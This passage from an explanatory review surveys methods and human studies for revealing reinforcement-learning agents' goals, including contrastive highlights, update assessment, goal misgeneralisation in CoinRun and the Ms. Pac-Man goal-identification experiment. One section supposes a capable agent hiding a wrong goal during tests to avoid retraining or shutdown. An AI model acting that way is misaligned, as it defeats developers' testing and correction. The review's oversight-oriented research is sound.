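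A developer with only one agent can compare the action it chose with its second-best action. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, adapted DISAGREEMENTS to do this and called the result contrastive highlights. In every state, the program makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for a fixed number of steps. It uses the agent's own value estimates to rank the states by how much worse this outcome is than that of the agent's actual choice, and shows viewers the two outcomes side by side.

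In two studies, with 90 and 50 participants, viewers ranked the reward priorities of three agents. They did best when they saw contrastive highlights together with bar charts that split the expected reward by source, and less well with either alone. As in earlier experiments, viewers' confidence and satisfaction did not reflect the differences in accuracy.

Without the charts, a contrastive clip can still fit several aims. In the original corridor, the alternative clip would show the agent stepping back, turning round and walking to cell 5. An agent rewarded for the coin or for reaching cell 5 would do this.

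### Judging an update

People may also have to compare two versions of the same agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied people who corrected an agent's behaviour and then had to decide whether to keep the updated version. The agent moved around a small grid where a blue ball was worth 4 points, a green ball 2, a red ball −2, lava −3 and each step −0.1. Participants knew these values.

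In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any action they disagreed with. The program then offered them a new policy from a set that the researchers had trained in advance with different rewards, choosing the one that best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They divided 280 people into four groups:

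| Group | People | What the group saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message. The program adopted the update automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had made corrections |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on one of 18 boards, chosen at random |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The salient-contrast group was best at choosing the version with the higher average score across the 18 boards. It did significantly better than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the other two groups (p < 0.0001 for each). Its advantage over the same-board group came mostly from harmful updates, which it judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group.

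The same-board group was better at judging which version did best on the board it had seen. For helpful updates, 89.8% of its judgements about that board were correct, compared with 77.7% in the salient-contrast group. It also rated the demonstration higher for how well it showed the effect of the group's corrections. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations, so Solomon and colleagues would have missed the problem with harmful updates if they had asked only for ratings.

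In the notice-only group, 65% of updates raised the average score, so accepting every update would usually have been right. A demonstration is most useful when it reveals that an update did not raise the score.

The method finds the salient board by scoring both versions with the reward function that participants knew. A developer who doesn't know which outcomes the agent is pursuing can't do this, but could still look for boards where the two versions take very different routes. A single board can also mislead. Suppose an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on an eighteenth. The update is slightly better on average, but a viewer who sees only the board with the largest difference will probably reject it.

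### Deciding when to take over

Someone supervising an agent has to compare how it acts with how they would act themselves. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) considers a person who can stop an agent at any time and take control for a fixed number of steps, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The person needs to know where the agent acts badly enough to justify that penalty.

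The paper proposes three ways to score a possible summary. The first measures how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the agent's Q-values, and the second measures how accurately a program can reconstruct the Q-values from it. The third, the only one the researchers tested on people for this task, measures how well a program can learn to copy the agent from the clips in the summary. The program predicts the agent's actions in other recordings, and the summary's score is the average log probability that the program gives to the actions the agent took.

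Suppose a car drives normally in three lanes and badly in the fourth, and a quarter of the test recordings come from the fourth. With a summary that leaves out this lane, the program might give the action the car took a probability of 0.9 in the other lanes but only 0.1 in the fourth. The summary's score is the average log probability, 0.75 × ln 0.9 + 0.25 × ln 0.1, or about −0.65. With a summary that covers all four lanes, the program might give a probability of 0.8 everywhere, for a score of about −0.22. The second summary scores higher because it shows how the car drives in the fourth lane.

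There are too many possible summaries to score them all, so Menkes and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of clips and repeatedly combines clips from the sets that score well.

In the experiment, a simulated car drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants watched a five-episode summary that scored either high or low on the method's measure. They then saw pairs of driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. People who had seen a high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02). Because the experiment compared high-scoring summaries with low-scoring ones, it doesn't show whether the method is better than HIGHLIGHTS or random clips.

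The score also doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. Menkes and colleagues argue that a car changing lanes needlessly on an empty road isn't worth stopping, so there is little reason to include it in a summary. Yet a score based on copying the agent gives this behaviour the same weight as a dangerous mistake that occurs equally often. In a pilot study, people who saw collisions in a summary tended to match it with other scenes with collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. A summary with one crash may therefore lead people to take over too often.

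### Changing the corridor

In the original corridor, an agent rewarded for the coin, one rewarded for reaching cell 5 and one that loses 1 for every step all take the same straight path. The developer has to change the corridor to tell them apart.

To tell the agents apart, the developer has to change where they start as well as move the coin. If the coin is in cell 2 and the agents start in cell 1, they all pick it up on their way to the right. If they start in cell 3 instead, and the episode still ends only in cell 5, the coin-seeker goes left while the other two go right.

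In a second test, the developer removes the coin and makes cell 2 another exit. The agent with the step cost goes left, because that exit is closer, while the agent rewarded for cell 5 goes right. The table shows the Q-values of moving left and right from cell 3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward | Coin in cell 2, exit in cell 5 | No coin, exits in cells 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for the coin | Left (10 against 8.1) | No preference |
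| 10 for reaching cell 5 | Right (7.29 against 9) | Right (0 against 9) |
| −1 per step | Right (−3.44 against −1.9) | Left (−1 against −1.9) |

Two short clips thus distinguish three reward functions that no number of clips from the original corridor could tell apart. The clips can't distinguish the step cost from a reward of 9 for reaching any exit, but these two differ only by potential shaping, so the agent would act the same way under either.

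An agent that has only learned to keep moving right is harder to tell apart from the agent rewarded for cell 5, because the two act the same in both tests. They might act differently in a longer corridor, so the developer could add a cell 6 and start the agent there. Only the agent rewarded for cell 5 would turn back.

### CoinRun

The same ambiguity affects neural networks trained on more complicated games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

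In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the coin was in a random place instead, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often.

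These results did not show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, so the researchers made the wall permeable, much like adding a cell 6 to the corridor. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it seems to have learned to move right.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different aim. Across 950 images, they were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, yet the agent kept going. A method that selects the high points in V(s) would have chosen the moments beside the wall, and a viewer might have concluded that the agent's aim was to reach the wall.

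Another agent learned to collect keys, although it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. A summary of its behaviour in training would have shown an agent that was good at opening chests.

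Clips from altered levels can also mislead if people choose only the most striking ones. The web page *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies a paper, describes its CoinRun videos as cherry-picked. Such clips show that an agent sometimes runs past the coin, but not how often.

### Why ordinary recordings could not reveal the aim

If the coin is at the end of every recorded level, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that moves right can produce exactly the same recordings. HIGHLIGHTS, random selection, and Sequeira and Gervasio's methods would all select examples that fit both policies. DISAGREEMENTS would select nothing, because the two policies never disagree in these levels.

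*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. For a mouse rewarded for finding cheese, a maze with the cheese in the top-left corner does not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but a maze with the cheese elsewhere usually does.

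A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to correct the agent. If they make up one level in a thousand and the maximum reward per level is 1, ignoring the cheese lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops slightly short of perfection can easily leave the error in place. In two of the researchers' three environments, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough.

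Rare distinguishing levels are also easy to miss in recordings. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, 50 recorded games have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and about 3,000 games are needed for a 95% chance. Even if a recording includes such a level, HIGHLIGHTS might give a low score to the moment when the agent passes the coin, because the agent's value estimates hardly depend on the coin.

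### Probing an agent on purpose

A developer can instead put the agent in situations where the possible aims would lead to different actions. One way is to use a *counterfactual starting state*, a state that the agent would not normally start in or reach by itself, such as cell 3 with a coin behind it. Another is to change the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 versions of one maze, moving the cheese each time but keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Some agents reached the cheese in only some of the versions. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels reached it in more of them. Whether a given agent is pursuing the cheese may therefore have no single answer, and a clip of one altered maze could give the wrong impression of how the agent behaves in the others.

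More systematic probing takes many trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, in some cases followed by a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 kinds of object, including some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen, made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes for each pair, a total of 27,600 episodes.

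The agents' choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score for each object. The larger the difference between two objects' scores, the more likely the agent is to choose the higher-scoring object. A difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%. The researchers calculated scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, so a developer might be able to test only some pairs and estimate the rest.

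The scores also show that an agent's last training goal is a poor guide to its preferences. Agents often still preferred features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more in a similar test, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young could predict their own agents' preferences, but the contrast suggests that a developer can't safely assume another agent will follow the same pattern.

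Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning aims to make do with fewer tests. Amin and Singh's theoretical work, which allows the observer to choose the environment, suggests the following procedure:

1. List the reward functions that fit what the agent has done so far.
2. Work out how an optimal agent would act under each of them in every environment available for testing.
3. Put the real agent in the environment where these predictions differ most.
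4. Discard the reward functions that don't fit what it does, and repeat.

A single corridor test can distinguish the coin, cell 5 and step-cost rewards. The agent starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 2, and a side room off cell 3 provides a second exit. The agent rewarded for the coin goes left, the one rewarded for cell 5 goes right, and the one with the step cost enters the side room.

Planning such a test can take a lot of computation. With 20 reward functions and 1,000 possible environments, step 2 requires solving 20,000 planning problems. The result also depends on what the list includes. An agent that has learned to keep moving right would go right in this corridor too, and if the list doesn't include that possibility, the developer will conclude that the agent's aim is to reach cell 5.

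Abdel Sadek and colleagues used another kind of environment design to improve training. Their program finds levels in which the agent earns much less than the best possible reward and trains the agent on those more often. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these tend to be levels with the cheese away from the corner. In that maze, the method prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal when only 1% of the original training levels distinguished the two goals. In the game with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly.

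The same kind of search could find revealing clips of a finished agent, although the researchers did not use it for this. It requires only the intended reward function, so the developer would not have to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent had learned. But it would also find levels where the agent was incompetent, so someone would still have to work out whether the mouse had gone to the wrong place on purpose or got lost.

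Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish agents that pursue a goal from agents that don't in a small grid world. They compared how well an agent's path fitted a policy of heading for some square with how well it fitted a policy with no goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.067 for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the researchers consider possible.

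Probing is also harder outside a game, because the test situations can be too dangerous to create. Learning about a self-driving car's reward function might require driving it towards a pedestrian, and learning about a treatment program's might require giving a patient an unsuitable drug. A simulator avoids the danger, but the results apply to the real world only if the agent behaves the same way there.

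### Agents that act differently when tested

All these tests rely on the agent's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour elsewhere. The prediction can be wrong even without any deception, because a policy chooses its actions from what it observes, and an altered level may look different from a normal one in ways the developer hasn't noticed. For example, an agent could seek coins in short test corridors and still run past them in long ones.

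A more capable agent might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If its developers would retrain it or switch it off after bad results, an agent with the wrong goal could have a reason to hide it. Langosco and colleagues mention deception as a risk with advanced systems, though their experiments do not show it. The small game agents in this research had no obvious reason to behave differently in tests, since their training did not reward them for appearing to have different goals.

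More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem if the agent could recognise them all. Developers can make tests look as much like normal use as possible, or search records of normal use for situations in which agents with different aims would act differently. Searching the records avoids artificial tests, but such situations may be rare, and developers have to put the agent into use before they know its aim.

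## Testing whether viewers have identified the agent's goal

Viewers may misread a clip that could reveal the agent's goal, so researchers have to test what viewers understood. The results depend on the question researchers ask, because a viewer can pick the stronger of two agents, or predict an agent's next move, without knowing what the agent is rewarded for.

### Tests that viewers can pass without knowing the goal

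In the first experiments on HIGHLIGHTS, participants chose the better player. This tests whether clips convey skill, but skill can only be judged relative to a goal. If developers trained one Pac-Man agent to eat dots and another to lose its life as fast as possible, viewers who chose the dot-eater would be right by the game's score, but they might still believe that the other agent was trying and failing to survive.

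A common alternative is to ask viewers what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers can easily check the answers but viewers can sometimes guess them. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them requires little understanding of the goal. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, participants received a readable version of an Atari agent's policy and worked out which action it would produce. Someone could do this correctly without knowing the agent's goal.

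These tests need a control group, as *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows. Its 81 participants predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square, and had to work out which coloured objects it avoided. Guessing would get both scored predictions right 25% of the time. People who had seen only the agent's earlier choices reached 55%, and those who also read an explanation of the dangers and goals along each route reached 86%. Comparing the explanations only with guessing would have greatly overstated their benefit.

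Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking viewers for the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This question is closer to the agent's aim, but researchers have no agreed way of determining an agent's true sub-goal and might have to label the examples by hand. For the overall goal, they propose training several agents in one environment with different reward functions and asking viewers to match an agent with a description of its goal. The researchers know which reward function each agent was trained with, so they can mark the answers objectively.

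People's ratings of their own understanding are the easiest data to collect. Gyevnar and Towers accept these ratings as a record of what people prefer, but warn that they can depend on how the question is worded and who takes part. Earlier studies with Pac-Man found that people's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy.

### Measuring how well someone understands a reward function

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four measures for reward functions that are weighted sums of features:

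- *Free response*: people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions. Researchers convert each answer into a set of features and comparisons between their weights.
- *Feature sub-selection*: people pick the relevant features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, and give each a weight.
- *Preference elicitation*: people choose the best of several trajectories, and their score is the share of correct choices.
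- *Best demonstration*: people show the route they think is best for the robot, and their score depends on how much reward it would earn.

For free response and feature sub-selection, the score is the number of items shared by the person's answer and the truth, divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose a delivery robot's reward penalises steps and mud, with the larger penalty for mud. The truth then contains three items: the two features and the comparison. Someone who names both features but thinks steps have the larger penalty shares two items out of four and scores 0.5. Someone who mentions only mud scores 0.33. The person who has the trade-off backwards therefore scores higher, although they may make worse predictions.

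The formula for the best demonstration is

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

where R(ξ*) is the reward for the best route and R(ξᴴ) the reward for the person's route. If the best route earns 20 and the person's route 15, the score is 0.75. The formula fails if the totals are negative. On one of the delivery robot's maps, the road costs 6 points and the shortcut costs 7. Someone who wrongly chose the shortcut would score 1.17, higher than the perfect score of 1. Using the lost reward itself, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

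Asking about both features and routes is useful because someone who copies what the robot did on similar maps may choose good routes without being able to name any feature, while someone else may name every feature and still plan badly. Sanneman and Shah also propose adding the four scores together, but these two people could then get the same total.

Researchers could also ask viewers to rank several trajectories by the reward the agent would receive for them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a person's ranking with a reward function's ranking to help developers choose a function that fits somebody's preferences. The same comparison could test whether a viewer understands an agent. A viewer who believes in a reward function that differs from the true one only by potential shaping would not lose marks, because shaping doesn't change the order of complete trajectories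 from the same starting point. But the list must include trajectories that the plausible goals would rank differently. If every route to the coin also ends in cell 5 of the corridor, a perfect ranking won't show whether the viewer thinks the agent's goal is the coin.

The experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) used several measures to test how well people understood reward functions of differing complexity. People understood less, and reported a higher workload, when the function had more features. Giving them the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity. A test of clips should therefore include a group that reads the reward function instead. If this group also fails to predict the agent's routes, the difficulty may lie in planning, and poor results with clips would not show that viewers had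 missed the goal.

### The Ms. Pac-Man experiment

Towers and colleagues carried out the test of overall goals that Gyevnar and Towers had outlined. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents for ten million steps each, with different reward functions:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each energy pill (power pellet) and 1 for each ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for every step without losing a life |
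| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive |

They compared four explanations. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used text and a chart to show the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The other two explained only the next action, one in words and the other with a saliency map.

The researchers took 20 situations, five from each agent's play, and generated explanations of each situation for all four agents, so participants could not identify the goal from the situation alone. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, choosing one of the four goals and rating their confidence. This produced 400 answers for each kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

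| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The advantage of the video was spread across many participants. With video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. Nine people did so with expected rewards, eight with descriptions of the next action and five with saliency maps. Even so, the most accurate participant got only nine of the 16 questions right overall.

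### Which goals people confused

With video, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. More people mistook the dot-eater for the pill-and-ghost agent (46 of 100 answers) than identified it correctly (41). Towers and colleagues attribute such errors to overlapping strategies. An agent that earns nothing for energy pills may still eat one that lies on its route, and in a short video this looks like deliberate pursuit.

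The 69.3% figure probably overstates how clearly the videos showed that goal, because viewers also chose it too often for other agents. They gave this answer for 28 of the 100 videos of the agent trained to lose a life, and thought another 21 showed an agent trying to survive. The agents' behaviour may have caused some of these wrong answers. The researchers noticed that the agents occasionally pursued their goals poorly, and an agent that fails to get itself caught can easily look as though it is trying to escape.

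The agent trained to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it just from the minus signs on its chart of expected rewards. For this agent, 50.5% of answers were correct, compared with about 30% for the other three agents together. To tell those three apart, people had to connect the size and frequency of the rewards with events in the game.

The minus signs show how the designers wrote the reward function rather than how the agent behaves. If an episode ends when Pac-Man loses his life, the designers could have given the agent a reward of 5 for losing it and nothing at any other time. Discounting makes an early reward worth more, so the best policy would still be to lose the life as soon as possible, but the chart would show no negative numbers. Viewers' success with this agent is therefore weak evidence that people can infer goals from expected rewards.

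Descriptions of the next action worked best for the agent trained to survive, with 46.5% correct. However, people chose "survive" in 36% of all answers (144 of 400), so a preference for that answer could explain much of this success. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to die.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was eating dots. The researchers suggest that the parts of the screen viewers consider important for a given goal differ from those the neural network relies on. Overall accuracy was slightly below 25%, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

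### Confidence and ease

People were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only about 38% of those answers were right. Confidence was informative for the videos, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were correct. It was misleading for descriptions of the next action, where only 21% of "very confident" answers were correct.

The overall ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. People found the description of the next action almost as easy to use as the video and felt they understood it almost as well, but they were 24 percentage points less accurate with it. They rated the expected rewards lowest for both ease and understanding, yet their accuracy with this explanation was the second highest.

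Participants who took longer tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325, so differences in time account for about a tenth of the variance in accuracy.

### What the experiment leaves open

The program retrieved each video because it resembled the situation in the question, so the videos were not policy summaries. HIGHLIGHTS would have selected several important moments from across the agent's play. Such a summary might do better because it shows more of the agent's behaviour, or worse because it concentrates on escapes that all of the four agents except the one trying to die would make.

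Choosing from a list of four goals was also easier than real debugging. Participants could find the right goal by ruling out the other three, even if they could not have thought of it themselves, but a developer who suspects a fault has no list that is sure to contain the right answer. Participants also began with ideas about what a player wants, because Ms. Pac-Man is familiar. The study had no group that saw the situation without an explanation, so it does not show how much these ideas influenced the answers.

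Towers and colleagues would change several things about their study. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and four questions per explanation produced little data on each person. The researchers checked at the start that participants understood the instructions, but didn't check later whether they were still paying attention.

### Goal tests in 2026

No one seems to have replicated the Ms. Pac-Man experiment yet. The closest new test concerns language models. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a program that identifies which objectives a model's training has encouraged, such as longer answers. For each objective, the program selects a few prompts and shows how the model's responses to them changed during training.

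The program gives priority to examples that closely follow the overall trend and come from different groups of prompts. To measure variety, it counts the examples from each group and adds up the square roots of the counts. Five examples from one group score √5, or about 2.2, while one example from each of five groups scores 5.

Participants saw either selected or randomly chosen examples and picked the agent's objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with selected examples and 25.5% with random ones, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Selection helped, but most answers were still wrong. As in machine teaching, the program already had a description of the objective when it selected the examples, so the result does not show that people could discover an unknown objective from a general summary.

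*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language model repairs a broken agent instead of answering questions about it. The model is given an explanation method, which is scored by how well the repaired agent performs. In one example, the designers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent stays near small treasures. The benchmark includes a control condition with no explanation method, which the researchers consider important because, in an earlier test of explanations of language models, no method did better than having no explanation.

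The benchmark has no results yet. Success would be good evidence that an explanation is useful, but it would not prove that anyone had identified the agent's goal. The language model can read the source code and run its own experiments, and it never has to describe the fault. Rachum and colleagues chose faults they expect to require reasoning about behaviour as well as code.

### A direct test of selected summaries

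Septon and colleagues' experiment is the nearest existing test of whether selected clips reveal an agent's priorities, but it gave viewers the sources of reward to compare. It also had no control group that saw nothing of the agent's play, because every group saw either short videos or still images with bar charts. A more direct test could work as follows:

1. Train several agents in an unfamiliar game, using plain shapes so that nobody can guess what they are worth. Reward some agents for touching a blue square that is always at the end of the level, others for touching a blue square that moves around, and others for reaching the end.
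2. Before recruiting anyone, run each agent in several hundred levels with the square away from the end, and record where it goes. As in CoinRun, some agents rewarded for the square will probably head for the end instead.
3. Assign viewers at random to one of five groups. Four groups see HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, random clips, clips from the altered levels, or no clips at all. The fifth reads the reward function. All the sets of clips last equally long.
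4. Ask viewers what the agent is trying to achieve and why they think so. Then ask them to predict where it will go in new levels with the square away from the end. Only after that, show them a list of goals that includes "can't tell", and ask how confident they are.
5. Have two people who don't know which group a viewer was in mark the open answers, once against the training reward and once against the aim measured in step 2.

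Viewers have to answer the open question before they see the list, because the list would suggest answers. Open answers can also reveal mistakes that a list leaves out. In *Grounding Insight* (2026), observers of a robot that was still learning often took its exploration for random behaviour, and one decided that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal". Asking viewers for their reasons shows how they reached their answers. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) sorted participants by how they reasoned and found that those who reasoned about rewards predicted the robot's behaviour best.

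Open answers take more work to score, but researchers have used them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues scored 124 participants' descriptions of how an agent in a strategy game worked. Only the people who saw both saliency maps and bars showing the sources of expected reward scored significantly higher than the control group.

Marking the answers twice matters most for an agent that was rewarded for the blue square but learned to head for the end. A viewer who says "it wants the square" is right about the training reward but wrong about what the agent will do. Goal identification only tests the answer against the training reward, but the predictions in step 4 would reveal the mistake.

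In the ordinary levels, this agent may behave exactly like one that does seek the square. Viewers who see only clips from those levels should therefore choose "can't tell", and a confident answer would be unjustified even if it were correct. The test would show whether selected clips make people more accurate or only more certain. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips could easily make them only more certain, because a skilful run to the square looks purposeful.

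Such a test would need many people. Suppose random clips lead to 25% correct answers and selected clips to 40%, roughly the difference that Chen and colleagues found. With one answer per person, the researchers would need about 150 people in each group, or 750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if each person judged several agents. They would also have to train more than one agent of each kind, because a single agent might have a peculiar habit that lets viewers identify it.
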